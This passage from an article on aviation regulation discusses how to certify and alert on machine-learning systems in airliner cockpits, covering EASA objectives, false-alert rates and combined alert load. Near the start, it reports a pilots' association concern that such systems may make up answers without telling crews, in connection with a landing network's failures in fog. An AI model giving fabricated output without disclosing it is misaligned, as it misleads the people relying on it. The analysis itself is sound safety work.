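The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that a system may stop giving answers at the edge of its intended conditions, or make up an answer "without disclosing this to the end user". The landing network's failures in the fog at Charlotte justify this concern.

The association's proposed remedies are harder to accept in full. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable and wants people to remain the only decision-makers. Understanding how a network works could help investigators and engineers, but a crew on approach still wouldn't know that a particular image had misled the network. Conventional computers on airliners can also overrule pilots in some cases already, as the A330's stall protection does. The association makes a stronger case for holding AI to the same standards as any other aircraft system.

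Manufacturers worry more about having to satisfy two regulators in different ways. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that duplicate certification could make some useful systems too expensive, and recommend joint trial projects and mutual recognition of approvals. A common approach to alerts would also mean that pilots would not have to learn different meanings for the same kind of message.

### What the rules leave open

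The new objectives supplement the established alerting rule, 14 CFR 25.1322, and its European counterpart. The alerting rule covers how alerts must behave, and EXP-19 adds a reason to alert the crew, namely that a learned system has become unsafe to use. The concept paper tells designers to fit the system's colours and sounds into the existing scheme, so a camera could use red only for warnings.

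Neither the alerting rule nor these objectives set an acceptable rate of false alerts. Under the rule, designers must minimise the effects of such alerts, and EXP-19 calls only for information "in a timely manner". Without figures like those for satellite landing guidance, a camera's manufacturer could train crews to handle messages from its monitor, as EXP-18 specifies, even if the messages came far too often. EASA accepts that current technology may not meet some of its objectives.

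A limit for each system would still not control the total number of alerts. Suppose an airliner has ten learned systems, each giving a false alert on one flight in 500. If the alerts are independent, the crew will get at least one on about one flight in 50. If fog sets off several monitors together, fewer flights will have false alerts, but those that do will have several at once. The concept paper recognises that users may not know how to respond to "cascading AI failures". Because approval begins with individual products, someone would also have to assess the combined alert load across the cockpit.

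The third gap is the lack of tests with several realistic alerts at once. Objective HF-26 is for designers to reduce errors caused by poor design, and the paper suggests "rigorous user testing" with a wide range of users. It does not specify that these tests should include the other alerts that the same fault would cause, which Boeing left out when it tested pilots' responses to MCAS. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that regulators ask whether the crew's expected role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations". A regulator could use that question to demand a simulator test in which fog disables the camera during a busy approach, another system fails at the same time, and the pilots have not been told what to expect.
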